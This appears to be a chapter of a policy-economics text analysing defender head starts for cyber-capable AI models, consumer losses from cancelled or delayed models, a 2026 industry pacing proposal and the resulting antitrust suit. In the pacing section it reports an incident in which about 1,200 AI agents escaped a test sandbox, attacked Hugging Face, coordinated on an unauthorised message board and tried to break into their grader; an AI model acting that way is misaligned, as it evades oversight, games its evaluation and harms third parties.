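*The Oracle's Gambit* examines how long defenders should have a model before attackers get it. It uses a game in which the developer chooses the length of this head start, and then a defender and an attacker compete over one to three security flaws for 48 weeks. A head start of zero is an ordinary public release. The developer can also withhold the model from both sides for all 48 weeks.

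Each week, each side attempts one step, and its AI model determines the chance of success. The defender has to find the flaw, write a repair, test it and send it out. Users then take nine weeks to install it everywhere, based on an average repair time of 63 days in the software industry. The attacker only has to find the flaw, or learn about it from the published repair, and turn it into a working attack.

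Nobody has measured the weekly chances directly. Landolt and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.1 play the roles of five security experts, including a malware specialist and a compliance officer, and estimate the chances from published test results. The averages for three of the five models they rated are below.

| Model | Find the flaw | Build an attack | Write a repair | Test a repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
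| GPT-4o | 7% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 22% | 14% | 24% | 29% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 31% | 26% | 31% | 37% |

If a step succeeds with probability κ each week, it takes 1/κ weeks on average. With Mythos Preview, a defender therefore needs on average 1/0.31 + 1/0.31 + 1/0.37 weeks for the first three steps and one more week to send out the repair, or 10.2 weeks in total. The next table gives such averages for a single flaw, ignoring what the attacker can learn from a published repair.

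| Defender's model | Attacker's model | Weeks until the repair goes out | Weeks until the attack is ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 34.7 | 39.3 |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.6 | 13.2 | 11.7 |
| Mythos Preview | Mythos Preview | 10.2 | 7.1 |
| Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 | 10.2 | 11.7 |

When both the attacker and the defender move from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the defender works faster but falls further behind the attacker. If only the defender has Mythos Preview, it releases the repair first.

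The full game gives a similar result. Landolt and colleagues measure the defender's welfare in negative numbers, where one unit is the damage from a week's attack on a completely unprotected flaw. If both sides move from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, welfare improves only slightly, from −13.79 to −13.22, and the frequency of attacks rises from 0.27 to 0.34. If the attacker stays on Opus 4.6 while the defender has Mythos Preview, welfare improves to −9.47 and the frequency of attacks falls to 0.26. Welfare depends much more on the gap between the two sides than on the capability level they share.

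The developer chooses the head start W that maximises

u(W) − c × W

where u is the defender's welfare and c is what each week of delay costs the developer. With c at 0.05 and two flaws, the best head start for Mythos Preview is 24 weeks, or about 168 days. Compared with a public release, it raises the defender's welfare by 3.48 and costs the developer 1.2. With one flaw, the best head start is 12 weeks.

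Landolt and colleagues varied the estimated chances at random, based on how much the five simulated experts disagreed. Some head start was best in 95 per cent of the trials for Mythos Preview and in at least 80 per cent for each earlier model. But one AI model played all five experts, so the trials can't reveal a mistake that all five share. Landolt and colleagues also assumed the loss from delay, choosing a value from the range in which the best option is neither an immediate release nor the longest possible wait. They treat the result as support for a head start, not as a precise estimate of how many days it should last.

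The calculation leaves out what ordinary consumers lose by waiting. In the earlier example, a new model added $12 billion a year for its users, so a 24-week wait would cost them $5.5 billion. If the two flaws in the game were the only ones in the world, society would break even on the head start only if a week's attack on an unprotected flaw did about $1.6 billion in damage. If the head start helped equally with 1,000 separate pairs of flaws, the break-even damage would fall to $1.6 million per flaw for each week of attack. Selling a version like Fable immediately would avoid most of the $5.5 billion loss. It could also make the head start last longer, since attackers would still lack the full cyber functions after the model went on sale.

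In this game, withholding the model from everyone gives defenders no head start. This doesn't count against cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra, because OpenAI was concerned about the model's own behaviour, and defenders would have had the same faulty product.

### Whom a restriction delays

*The Oracle's Gambit* assumes that attackers can get the new abilities only from the developer. In practice, they may steal a model, train one on another model's answers or download one from a foreign rival. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) accounts for these substitutes in its analysis of open-weight releases. In that analysis, if skilled attackers find substitutes sooner than ordinary defenders do, withholding a model mostly delays the defenders.

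The model ranks release policies by

W(r) = ∫ e^(−ρt) × (b(t) − H(t)) dt − I

where the integral runs from the release date into the indefinite future. For a policy r, b is the yearly benefit to users, including privacy, competition and control over their own systems. H is the expected yearly harm, which rises with the attackers' lead over defenders and also includes misuse by amateurs. The factor e^(−ρt) gives later years less weight, and I is a one-time loss for damage that nobody can undo, such as copies of a model that nobody can recall. Of the models discussed so far, this is one of the few that count users' benefits and security harm together.

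Commey assumes that skilled attackers find a substitute for the model at a yearly rate of 0.95 and defenders at 0.70, or average waits of 1.05 and 1.43 years. After one year, 61 per cent of attackers and 50 per cent of defenders would have one. An open release would give the model to everyone else, adding 39 percentage points for attackers and 50 for defenders. If the attackers' rate were 0.2 and the defenders' 1.5, a release would add 82 percentage points for attackers and only 22 for defenders.

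This comparison alone doesn't decide whether to release a model. Amateur attackers have few other ways to get a strong model, so an open release gives them almost all of its power. Withholding the model can therefore be right even if it delays skilled attackers less than defenders. But if users lose enough other benefits, withholding can be wrong even when it delays attackers more than defenders.

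Commey compares four policies, once with a single set of assumptions and then with 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs.

| Policy | Welfare under the main assumptions | Share of combinations in which it is best |
|---|---|---|
| Selected defenders first, open weights later | −1.07 | 31.3% |
| Open weights with safeguards at once | −1.11 | 43.6% |
| Access only through the developer | −1.46 | 18.3% |
| Open weights with few restrictions at once | −1.96 | 6.8% |

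The shares depend on the ranges Commey chose for the inputs, so they are not probabilities. Access only through the developer is best in 7.7 per cent of combinations with narrower ranges and 32.3 per cent with wider ones. Its share also falls from 31.5 per cent to 6.5 per cent as the benefits of wider access grow from the lowest quarter of their range to the highest. The choice of policy therefore depends at least as much on what users gain from a release as on how quickly attackers find substitutes.

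Mythos and Astra don't fit the top row, because their developers run them on their own computers and have not published the weights. But Commey's formula for a head start applies to them too. Let μ be the yearly rate at which selected defenders put protection in place, λ the rate at which attackers find a substitute, and τ the length of the head start in years. The chance that a defender is protected before attackers have either the model or a substitute is

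μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Commey's main assumptions are that defenders take just under five months on average (μ = 2.5) and attackers just over a year (λ = 0.95). A 168-day head start then succeeds 58 per cent of the time, and even an unlimited one succeeds only 72 per cent of the time. If defenders take two years on average and attackers three months, a one-year head start succeeds only 11 per cent of the time.

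Commey cites a July 2026 finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that the best open-weight models perform about as well on cybersecurity tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. A 168-day head start is about five and a half months, so a downloadable substitute might appear around when it ends. This lag is only a rough guide, because some attackers may get a substitute sooner and others may take months to learn to use one.

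### What one cancelled model costs consumers

To estimate what consumers lose when a developer cancels a model, multiply three numbers:

loss = quality gap × users × months

The quality gap is how much more the cancelled model would have been worth to each user per month than the best alternative, after subtracting the price of each. The months are counted from the planned release until a substitute arrives. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra almost two months before GPT-6.2 Astra came out, but customers were not due to get GPT-6.1 Astra until October. They therefore waited 17 to 47 days, depending on which day in October it was planned for.

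Suppose 20 million people would have used GPT-6.1 Astra, and it would have been worth $10 a month more to each of them than GPT-6 Astra. If they have to wait 1.5 months and GPT-6 Astra is their only alternative, they lose $300 million in total.

They had other models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, a lighter model that OpenAI says comes close to Astra. According to Infobae, GPT-6.1 Sol costs $2 per million tokens of input and $10 per million of output. GPT-6.2 Astra costs $8 and $40, which is 20 per cent less than GPT-6 Astra, so GPT-6 Astra must have cost $10 and $50, five times as much as Sol.

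The example below uses invented values for a business that processes 100 million input tokens and 20 million output tokens a month. It assumes that GPT-6.1 Astra would have cost as much as GPT-6 Astra.

| Model | Value of the work | Bill | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Astra (cancelled) | $10,000 | $2,000 | $8,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $9,500 | $2,000 | $7,500 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $8,000 | $400 | $7,600 |

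The business switches to Sol and loses $400 a month. If Sol's work were worth more than $8,400, the business would have chosen it anyway and would lose nothing from the cancellation. A cheap substitute can therefore remove the loss even when it is clearly the weaker model. It helps customers less when only the strongest model can finish their tasks, since a low price doesn't make up for work that fails.

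Rivals also offered substitutes. Fable 5.1 was already on sale, and Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, eight days before GPT-6.2 Astra. Goel reports in *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities* that Anthropic cut Fable's input price from $10 to $8 per million tokens, below GPT-6 Astra's. OpenAI then priced GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 too. The company may have planned this before Anthropic's cut, but the cancellation didn't stop prices from falling. If all these alternatives closed four-fifths of the quality gap, consumers lost $60 million instead of $300 million.

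### When every developer waits

The loss is much larger if all developers delay releases at once. In the surveys described earlier, the average monthly value of AI to American users rose by $26.50 over eight months, or about $3.30 per month. Suppose that better models accounted for $3 of that $3.30, and that all developers stop releasing new models for six months. The loss per user then grows from zero to $18 a month, averaging $9. For 115.3 million users over six months, that comes to $6.2 billion.

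This is about 100 times the $60 million loss from the single cancelled model. The average quality gap is four and a half times as large because no rival fills it. Nearly six times as many people lose, and they wait four times as long. If developers then resume where they left off, users remain six months behind and lose another $2.1 billion a month until the developers catch up.

How much consumers lose therefore depends mainly on whether they can switch to another developer. A cancellation would have hurt consumers more in a market with two developers, because they would have had only one alternative.

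### Who goes without

Averages don't show the effect on people who have no good substitute. Quick Online Tips' *What Is Claude Mythos?* (2026) notes that Anthropic's free plan includes neither Fable nor Opus. The reason is price more than safety, but it means people who can't pay don't benefit when a developer sells a safer version of its best model.

Small software makers may fare worse than individuals. Firefox users benefited from Mozilla's access to Mythos Preview without using the model themselves, but people who rely on software from companies that Anthropic didn't select got no such help. During the head start, those companies and their attackers both have Opus 4.6, and by the averages above, the attack is ready 1.5 weeks before the repair. Once everyone has Mythos Preview, that gap grows to 3.1 weeks. *The Oracle's Gambit* includes only one defender, who always gets the model first,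 so its estimates don't cover these companies.

Anthropic has since widened access. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, it announced efforts to reach more security teams. Organisations can now apply for Mythos 5.2. Help Net Security reports that business customers can also use it through Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws, without joining the verification programme for cybersecurity. This helps companies that can afford it, but a volunteer who maintains widely used free software may have neither the budget nor the time to apply.

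Researchers are worse off when safeguards don't distinguish their work from an attack. For most research tasks, a biologist using Fable gets an answer from an older model unless her institution has access to Mythos. The harm can be greater in an emergency. Commey describes how commercial models refused to analyse records of the July 2026 attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, so the company's staff used an open-weight model on their own computers. Commey suggests that hospitals, power companies and similar organisations keep such a model ready, or that developers set up an emergency service for responders whose identity they have checked.

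Access also differs between countries. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026) announced that American public-sector security teams could use Mythos 5.2 once Anthropic had verified them. Other countries benefit only if those teams report flaws in software that those countries also use. Open-weight models are a partial substitute. The AI Security Institute estimated that one long cybersecurity exercise cost about $85 with Opus and $1.19 with an open-weight model from DeepSeek. But the developer of Kimi K3, one of the largest open-weight models, recommends running it on at least 64 specialised chips, which many small countries and companies don't have.

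Landolt and colleagues note that a developer may make its partners' head start too short, because it counts its own losses from delay but not all the damage that attackers do. Commey points out that a developer may also restrict access for too long, because exclusive access brings in revenue and keeps customers dependent on the developer. Commey would tie the length of a head start to results, such as how many repairs the partners have tested and how much widely used free software they have covered. A developer would then have to show that its partners were using the time to protect other people.

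## The 2026 pacing proposal and the consumers' antitrust suit

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on all the leading AI developers to slow down. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) expressed support the same day. Six days later, four subscribers sued the companies for harming consumers. If all the leading developers slow down, customers have no better model to switch to. American antitrust law treats a joint slowdown much more harshly than one company's decision to wait, and it gives little weight to safety.

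### Amodei's three steps

One of the two reasons Amodei gives for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) is that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer. He attributes this mainly to developers using AI to build the next generation of models, which researchers call recursive self-improvement.

The other reason was an accident at OpenAI in July, during a test of how well AI agents could exploit security flaws. The law firm Holland & Knight reports that about 1,200 agents escaped from their isolated environment. About 95 per cent ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. Hundreds attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents also exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board and tried to break into the system that was grading them.

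Amodei accepts that the attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but he worries that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm that behaved as badly could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. At $300 billion in damage, delaying the 5 per cent improvement in the earlier survey example by a month would be worthwhile if it lowered the probability of such an attack by at least one in 420.

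His plan has three steps. First, each developer gives outside evaluators, such as the research group METR, the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Some bank supervisors similarly work inside the banks they oversee. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for its rivals. Second, developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits on the rate of progress. Holland & Knight says the limits could apply to the computing power used in training, the kind of training runs or the use of AI to improve AI. Third, governments seek agreement with authoritarian states. According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, this step has four levels, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause.

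Amodei wants to slow training rather than stop it. He thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about the dangers of stronger models from the weak ones available then. He believes that today an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. Consumers would still get better models under his plan, but they would wait longer for each improvement.

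The other chief executives supported the general idea but committed to little of the plan. Sam Altman agreed on the need to pace the frontier and said OpenAI would also admit outside evaluators. Elon Musk replied, "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither man endorsed the whole plan. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support.

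### What the subscribers allege

Four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed the suit on 18 September in a federal court in northern California. They want to represent paying subscribers to those services nationwide. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes the alleged agreement as made in public. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports the plaintiffs' claim that the companies reached it largely on 12 September. The plaintiffs also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several developers acknowledged that competition discourages any one company from slowing down, and asked governments to support a global effort to slow automated AI development.

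The consumers claim that they were injured by a loss of quality. If the companies improve their models more slowly than they would have under competition, subscribers get less for the same price. Suppose a better model would be worth $6.23 a month more to the average user, as in the earlier survey example, and an agreement delayed it by three months. Each user would lose about $19, and ten million subscribers would lose about $187 million. Successful antitrust plaintiffs can recover three times their loss, which would be about $561 million.

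The plaintiffs object to these rival companies agreeing among themselves to slow down, but accept that any of them may do so alone. According to The Indian Express, the plaintiffs call such an agreement a "shortcut" that replaces each company's own accountability with collective restraint. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs don't object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, or for an exemption from antitrust law.

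These are allegations, and the first dispute has been over procedure. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and to invoke arbitration, where a private arbitrator decides instead of a court. The plaintiffs opposed both efforts on 27 October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). In November a judge refused to let the company separate itself (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). That ruling doesn't settle whether the companies agreed to slow down or whether subscribers lost anything.

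The procedure still matters to consumers, because few people would bring their own case over $19. But consumers who win on procedure may still lose their antitrust claims. In a separate case about OpenAI's cloud computing, a California federal judge refused to send ChatGPT users' claims against Microsoft to arbitration but dismissed their antitrust claim, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*.

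The subscribers may also find it hard to prove a loss. In November Anthropic and OpenAI both released new models at lower prices. The subscribers would have to show that better models would have come sooner without an agreement. OpenAI did pause some of its training that autumn, but it did so after accidents of its own, which it could cite as an independent reason.

### When support becomes an agreement

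Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the American antitrust law of 1890, bans contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade. Plaintiffs must therefore show that the companies had an agreement. It doesn't have to be written or secret, and a public proposal that rivals publicly accept could be enough if it commits them to a common plan.

Customers who suspect that companies have made an agreement must allege facts that point to one, because similar behaviour can also result from independent decisions. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), telephone customers claimed that regional companies had agreed to stay out of one another's territories. The Supreme Court rejected the complaint because each company could have had its own reasons for not expanding.

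The statements of 12 September give the subscribers some evidence. The head of one company proposed limits on the speed of development, and three rivals supported him within hours. However, the brief replies from Altman and Musk set no speed or date, and Amodei had written that some kinds of coordination would need government support, which suggests he saw joint limits as something for the future. Each company can keep the clearest promise, to admit evaluators, without coordinating with the others.

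Altman wrote that "we do not believe we need to wait for an anti-trust exemption" to begin providing confidence in the companies' safety. The plaintiffs can present this as willingness to coordinate without permission, while OpenAI can say he was referring to evaluators and other steps it could take alone. Any private messages between the companies could matter more than their public ones.

### Why safety is a weak defence

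If a court finds an agreement, it must then decide which legal standard applies. Some agreements between competitors are automatically illegal, whatever good they did, including those that fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output. The court judges most others under the rule of reason, which weighs their effects on competition. Under *Ohio v. American Express* (2018), the plaintiffs must first show that the agreement harms competition. The defendants can then show that it also helps competition, and the plaintiffs can answer that a less restrictive arrangement would have helped as much.

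A pacing agreement could count as a restriction on output. Holland & Knight distinguishes an agreement to slow development from an agreement to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. A court would probably view the second more favorably. The companies could argue that slowing research is different from selling less, since they could serve more customers while improving their models more slowly. Courts usually treat an agreement as automatically illegal only when they know that kind of agreement well, and they have little experience with this kind.

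Even under the rule of reason, *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) makes a safety defence difficult. The society's code of ethics forbade engineers to compete on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to careless work and endanger the public. The Supreme Court held that defendants can't justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself is dangerous, because Congress has chosen competition and only Congress can make an exception.

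Good intentions did not help a group of Washington lawyers either, whom the city paid to defend poor clients. The lawyers together refused new cases until the city raised their pay. Higher pay might have improved their clients' defence, but in *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990) the Supreme Court held the boycott automatically illegal.

The legal test is very different from the economic test for a delay. Suppose an agreement costs users $3 billion and lowers the probability of a $3 trillion disaster by two in 1,000, which is worth $6 billion. Society gains a net $3 billion. A court that follows *Professional Engineers* would count the users' $3 billion loss but not the public's $6 billion gain.

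The companies could still argue that their own customers benefit, for example from a shared test that makes safe models easier to recognise. But that is a better argument for the shared test than for a limit on how fast models may improve.

### What rivals may do together

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives some protection to companies that do research jointly. Courts must judge such a venture under the rule of reason. If its members notify the antitrust agencies in time, a successful plaintiff can recover only the actual loss instead of three times as much. In the earlier example, that would be $187 million instead of $561 million.

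However, the Act generally doesn't protect an agreement that restricts its members' research outside the venture. Developers could set up a joint laboratory to study why AI agents escape from tests, but they could not use it to agree to slow their own work on stronger models. Holland & Knight concludes that existing laws only partly protect pacing agreements.

Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of an antitrust case can deter companies from cooperating even where that fear is unfounded. Anthropic asked regulators in 2024 to explain what kinds of safety cooperation the law permits. The table lists some forms of cooperation that Felstead discusses, with the main antitrust problem each could raise.

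| Form of cooperation | What developers would do | Possible antitrust problem |
|---|---|---|
| Safety testing | Run common tests, including on one another's models | Tests could reveal a rival's unreleased products |
| Incident sharing | Report accidents and near misses to one another | Reports could reveal business plans |
| Pooled computing | Share chips for safety work | Members could agree to leave fewer chips for customers |
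| Common standards | Adopt the same technical rules for safety | Rules could suit the members and exclude newcomers |
| Development pause | Stop if a model crosses a danger threshold | The pause itself restricts output |

Most of these forms would do consumers little harm, and some would help them. In the earlier example with equal companies, a safety programme that cost each company 5 reduced the number of companies from five to three. If the companies shared one programme and its cost, four would survive, each paying 1.25. Consumer surplus would be 46.1 instead of 40.5. Joint safety work can therefore protect entry, as long as newcomers can join on the same terms.

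Felstead suggests that Congress consider new protections modelled on existing laws for information sharing and joint research. Antitrust agencies could also publish guidance, which is quicker but doesn't bind private plaintiffs. A company can already ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a proposed arrangement, but a favourable answer would not have stopped ChatGPT subscribers from suing. Only a law can prevent such suits, and a law is the hardest of these protections to get.

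### The political response

Amodei asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Within days, President Trump rejected the calls for a slowdown. According to The New Indian Express, he called fear of AI a hoax and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The Indian Express reports that he wanted the existing criminal and civil courts to deal with wrongdoing. Those courts also hear antitrust suits, so the policy left the companies without the protection Amodei wanted.

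On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Nobody can enforce it in court. Because it also leaves each company free to choose its own pace, signing it is much less risky under antitrust law than agreeing on a shared pace.

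A president's support would not make a more ambitious agreement legal. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about and tacitly approved their programme to support petrol prices. The Supreme Court ruled that informal approval gave them no immunity. Even if the administration decides not to sue, subscribers and state governments still can.

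By November, Amodei was asking for a law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. It also describes first steps that Anthropic had taken voluntarily and alone. The plaintiffs themselves say that a company may take such steps alone without breaking antitrust law.

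The same month, four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, asked a California state court to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI from developing or releasing new models. Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building* reports that the nonprofits accuse the companies of endangering public health and interfering with people's use of their property, including computers. If the nonprofits won, subscribers would keep their existing products. Consumers would wait longer for new models than under Amodei's plan, but no company would have to make an agreement with a rival.

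### Slowing down without an agreement

Companies might also slow down because each expects to do better that way. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh work out when this can happen. In their model, two companies each choose a development speed between zero and one, which they can change at any time. Safety advances at a fixed speed g, which is less than one. A company's profit grows at rate α when it develops at full speed, and falls at a smaller rate β when its rival does. The risk of disaster arises only when the leading company is ahead of safety, and a disaster would permanently end both companies' profits.

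Suppose that α is 30 per cent a year, β is 20 per cent, and safety advances at half of full speed (g = 0.5). If both companies race, their profits grow by 10 per cent a year until a disaster happens. If both pace, meaning they advance only as fast as safety does, their profits grow by 5 per cent a year and there is no disaster. Racing therefore adds (1 − g) × (α − β), or 5 percentage points of growth. If the yearly hazard from racing is constant, the companies are better off pacing together when it is above 5 per cent.

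That doesn't mean they will. Suppose the leading company expects its rival to race regardless. If the leader slows down, it gives up (1 − g) × α, or 15 points of its own growth, and its rival's progress still reduces its profit. It then prefers to slow down only if the hazard is above 15 per cent. The example has three regions.

| Yearly hazard when capabilities are ahead of safety | What the companies do |
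|---|---|
| Below 5% | Both race |
| 5% to 15% | Both race or both pace, depending on what each expects |
| Above 15% | Both pace |

Pacing can last without a contract because neither company can gain a lasting lead by breaking it. If one speeds up, the other notices and races to keep up, and both end up in danger. In the middle region, however, each company's choice depends on what it expects the other to do, so two companies that expect a race will race, even though both would earn more by pacing.

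These results assume that companies respond only to their present capabilities and the state of safety. If they can also respond to past behaviour, the threat of a future race can help keep them slow. Even then, they race forever if the hazard is low enough and they discount the future heavily enough.

Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs. If safety advanced at 80 per cent of full speed instead of 50, the cutoffs would drop from 5 and 15 per cent to 2 and 6. Pacing would then be easier to sustain and consumers would face shorter delays, because companies could move faster while keeping pace with safety. But when the hazard builds gradually as capabilities move ahead of safety, a race remains possible even if safety advances at almost full speed.

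The companies in Gan's model race at a much higher risk than any in this example. The risk he assumes at full speed is equivalent to a constant hazard of about 92 per cent a year. The results differ largely because his companies choose their research share once and compete for a single prize, whereas those in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* watch each other, can respond, and win no prize for finishing first. Whether real developers would restrain themselves depends on which model describes them better.

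### What rivals can't see

A company may run a new model internally for months before its rivals learn of it. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag between gaining a capability and deploying it. A longer lag makes pacing harder to sustain, because a company can build a larger lead before its rival notices.

In the example, a company that secretly races for six months while its rival paces gets further ahead by the equivalent of three months of full-speed progress. Once it deploys that capability, its profit is nearly 8 per cent higher than if it had kept pacing. If it races secretly for only one month, the gain is just over 1 per cent. The temptation to cheat therefore depends on how long the racing can stay secret, as well as on the size of the risk.

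One drawback of release delays is that if a developer holds back a finished model for six months without saying anything about it, its rivals may assume the model is far ahead of theirs and speed up. Consumers then wait for the model even though the race hasn't slowed. The developer can reduce this problem by publishing the model's capabilities before release or by letting outside evaluators report on them. Public reports from evaluators also carry less antitrust risk than private exchanges of development plans between rivals.

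The model is also relevant to the antitrust suit. If companies believe the hazard is high, each has its own reason to slow down, so a joint slowdown is weaker evidence of an agreement. If they believe it is low, a joint slowdown is harder to explain without an agreement. If they believe it is moderate, a public statement could move both companies from racing to pacing by changing what each expects of the other. A chief executive's essay could do the most for safety in this case, but rivals' replies would also look most like acceptance of a proposal.

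The model leaves out consumers, so its results don't show that slowing down is good for them. It counts only profits, which companies protect by pacing together. Suppose that racing would raise the service's yearly value to users by $12 billion each year. Halving the speed for two years would cost users $12 billion during those years and leave the service worth $12 billion a year less than it would have been. Counting only the loss during those two years, pacing would have to lower the probability of a $3 trillion disaster by 0.4 percentage points to break even. The model also leaves out the public's losses from a disaster. If companies counted even some of those losses, they would have more reason to slow down.

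### Whether pacing protects the leaders

The French developer Mistral said that some established companies were "pushing for regulation designed to favour them over competitors". The Indian Express also quotes Raphael Auphan of Proton, a Swiss privacy software company, who called the proposal "totally self-serving". In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial races can make AI more dangerous, but doubts that the industry should regulate itself. He notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed slowing it.

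The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* predicts that only large companies could afford to comply with the rules. It reports that Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. That is $200 million a year, which would be 40 per cent of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million annually. A smaller developer would need fewer evaluators, but some of the cost would not shrink with its size. The article also questions the evaluators' independence. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but the article says some of its funding comes from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic.

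The reply is that a slowdown hurts the leaders most, since it holds them back while others catch up. This happens in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* because, under the pacing strategy, a company that is behind always races. A newcomer three months behind the leader would catch up in six months if it kept racing while the leader dropped to half speed. Consumers would then have another model of the same quality to choose from.

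But if a common rule holds both companies to half speed, the gap in capability never closes, and the newcomer needs six months instead of three to reach the leader's current level. Mistral's complaint is much stronger against such a rule than against one that binds only the companies at the frontier. Amodei himself writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work without losing their commercial advantage. Keeping that advantage makes it easier for the leaders to agree, but their competitors fear that outcome.

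A leading company may want protection from competition and also be right about the danger, so its motives don't settle the question. Regulators can test a proposal by asking whether it lets newcomers reach the frontier and whether the leaders would give up anything under it.

### An agreement, a standard or a statute

A slowdown could take at least three forms. The companies could agree on it privately, a regulator could supervise a safety standard that they must meet before continuing, or a statute could limit how fast anyone may advance.

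| | Private agreement | Government-supervised standard | Statutory limit on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices | Rise if cooperation spreads to prices or capacity | Rise if compliance drives companies out | Little direct effect, and may fall if chips move from research to customers |
| Entry | Outsiders can catch up unless members block them | Harder if the standard is expensive | Depends on whether newcomers may go faster than leaders |
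| Speed | Falls among members that keep their word | Falls by the time it takes to pass | Falls for every company under the law |

A private agreement is the riskiest option for consumers because it brings rivals together without oversight on buyers' behalf. If talks about speed led the five companies in the earlier quantity-competition example to act as a cartel, consumer surplus would fall from 50 to 18. Companies outside the agreement would limit this loss if they could offer something nearly as good, but they would also reduce the safety gain because they could keep racing.

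Under a government-supervised standard, companies don't need to agree on a speed. In Holland & Knight's example of a checkpoint, a model that can exploit software flaws at a certain rate must pass specified safety tests before its developer continues. A company that solves the safety problem sooner can continue sooner, which gives it a reason to compete on safety. The wait also gets shorter as methods improve. But as with licences, the standard has to measure the right dangers at a cost newcomers can afford.

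A statutory limit binds companies that would refuse to join an agreement, and a company that obeys it has not conspired with its rivals. It also removes the fear that rivals will move faster, at least within the United States. But consumers may have to wait even when a company could safely go faster, and Congress may take years to correct a limit that is too strict. A regulator with the power to raise the limit could correct it sooner.

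Speed is also hard to measure. The New Indian Express points out that satellites can count missiles, so limits on them could be verified. A data centre training a model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. Embedded evaluators could see the difference at American companies, but not at foreign developers that refuse to admit them. Alberto reports that the Chinese newspaper Global Times has described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI. If Chinese developers don't slow down, an American speed limit has the same gap as a national cap on developers.

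Congress could combine the three approaches by allowing joint safety work under a regulator's supervision while forbidding the companies to discuss prices, customers or capacity. It could also require the companies to publish their agreements and let newcomers take part on equal terms. If the antitrust exemption expired after a few years, companies seeking its renewal would have to show Congress what consumers had gained from the delayed releases.
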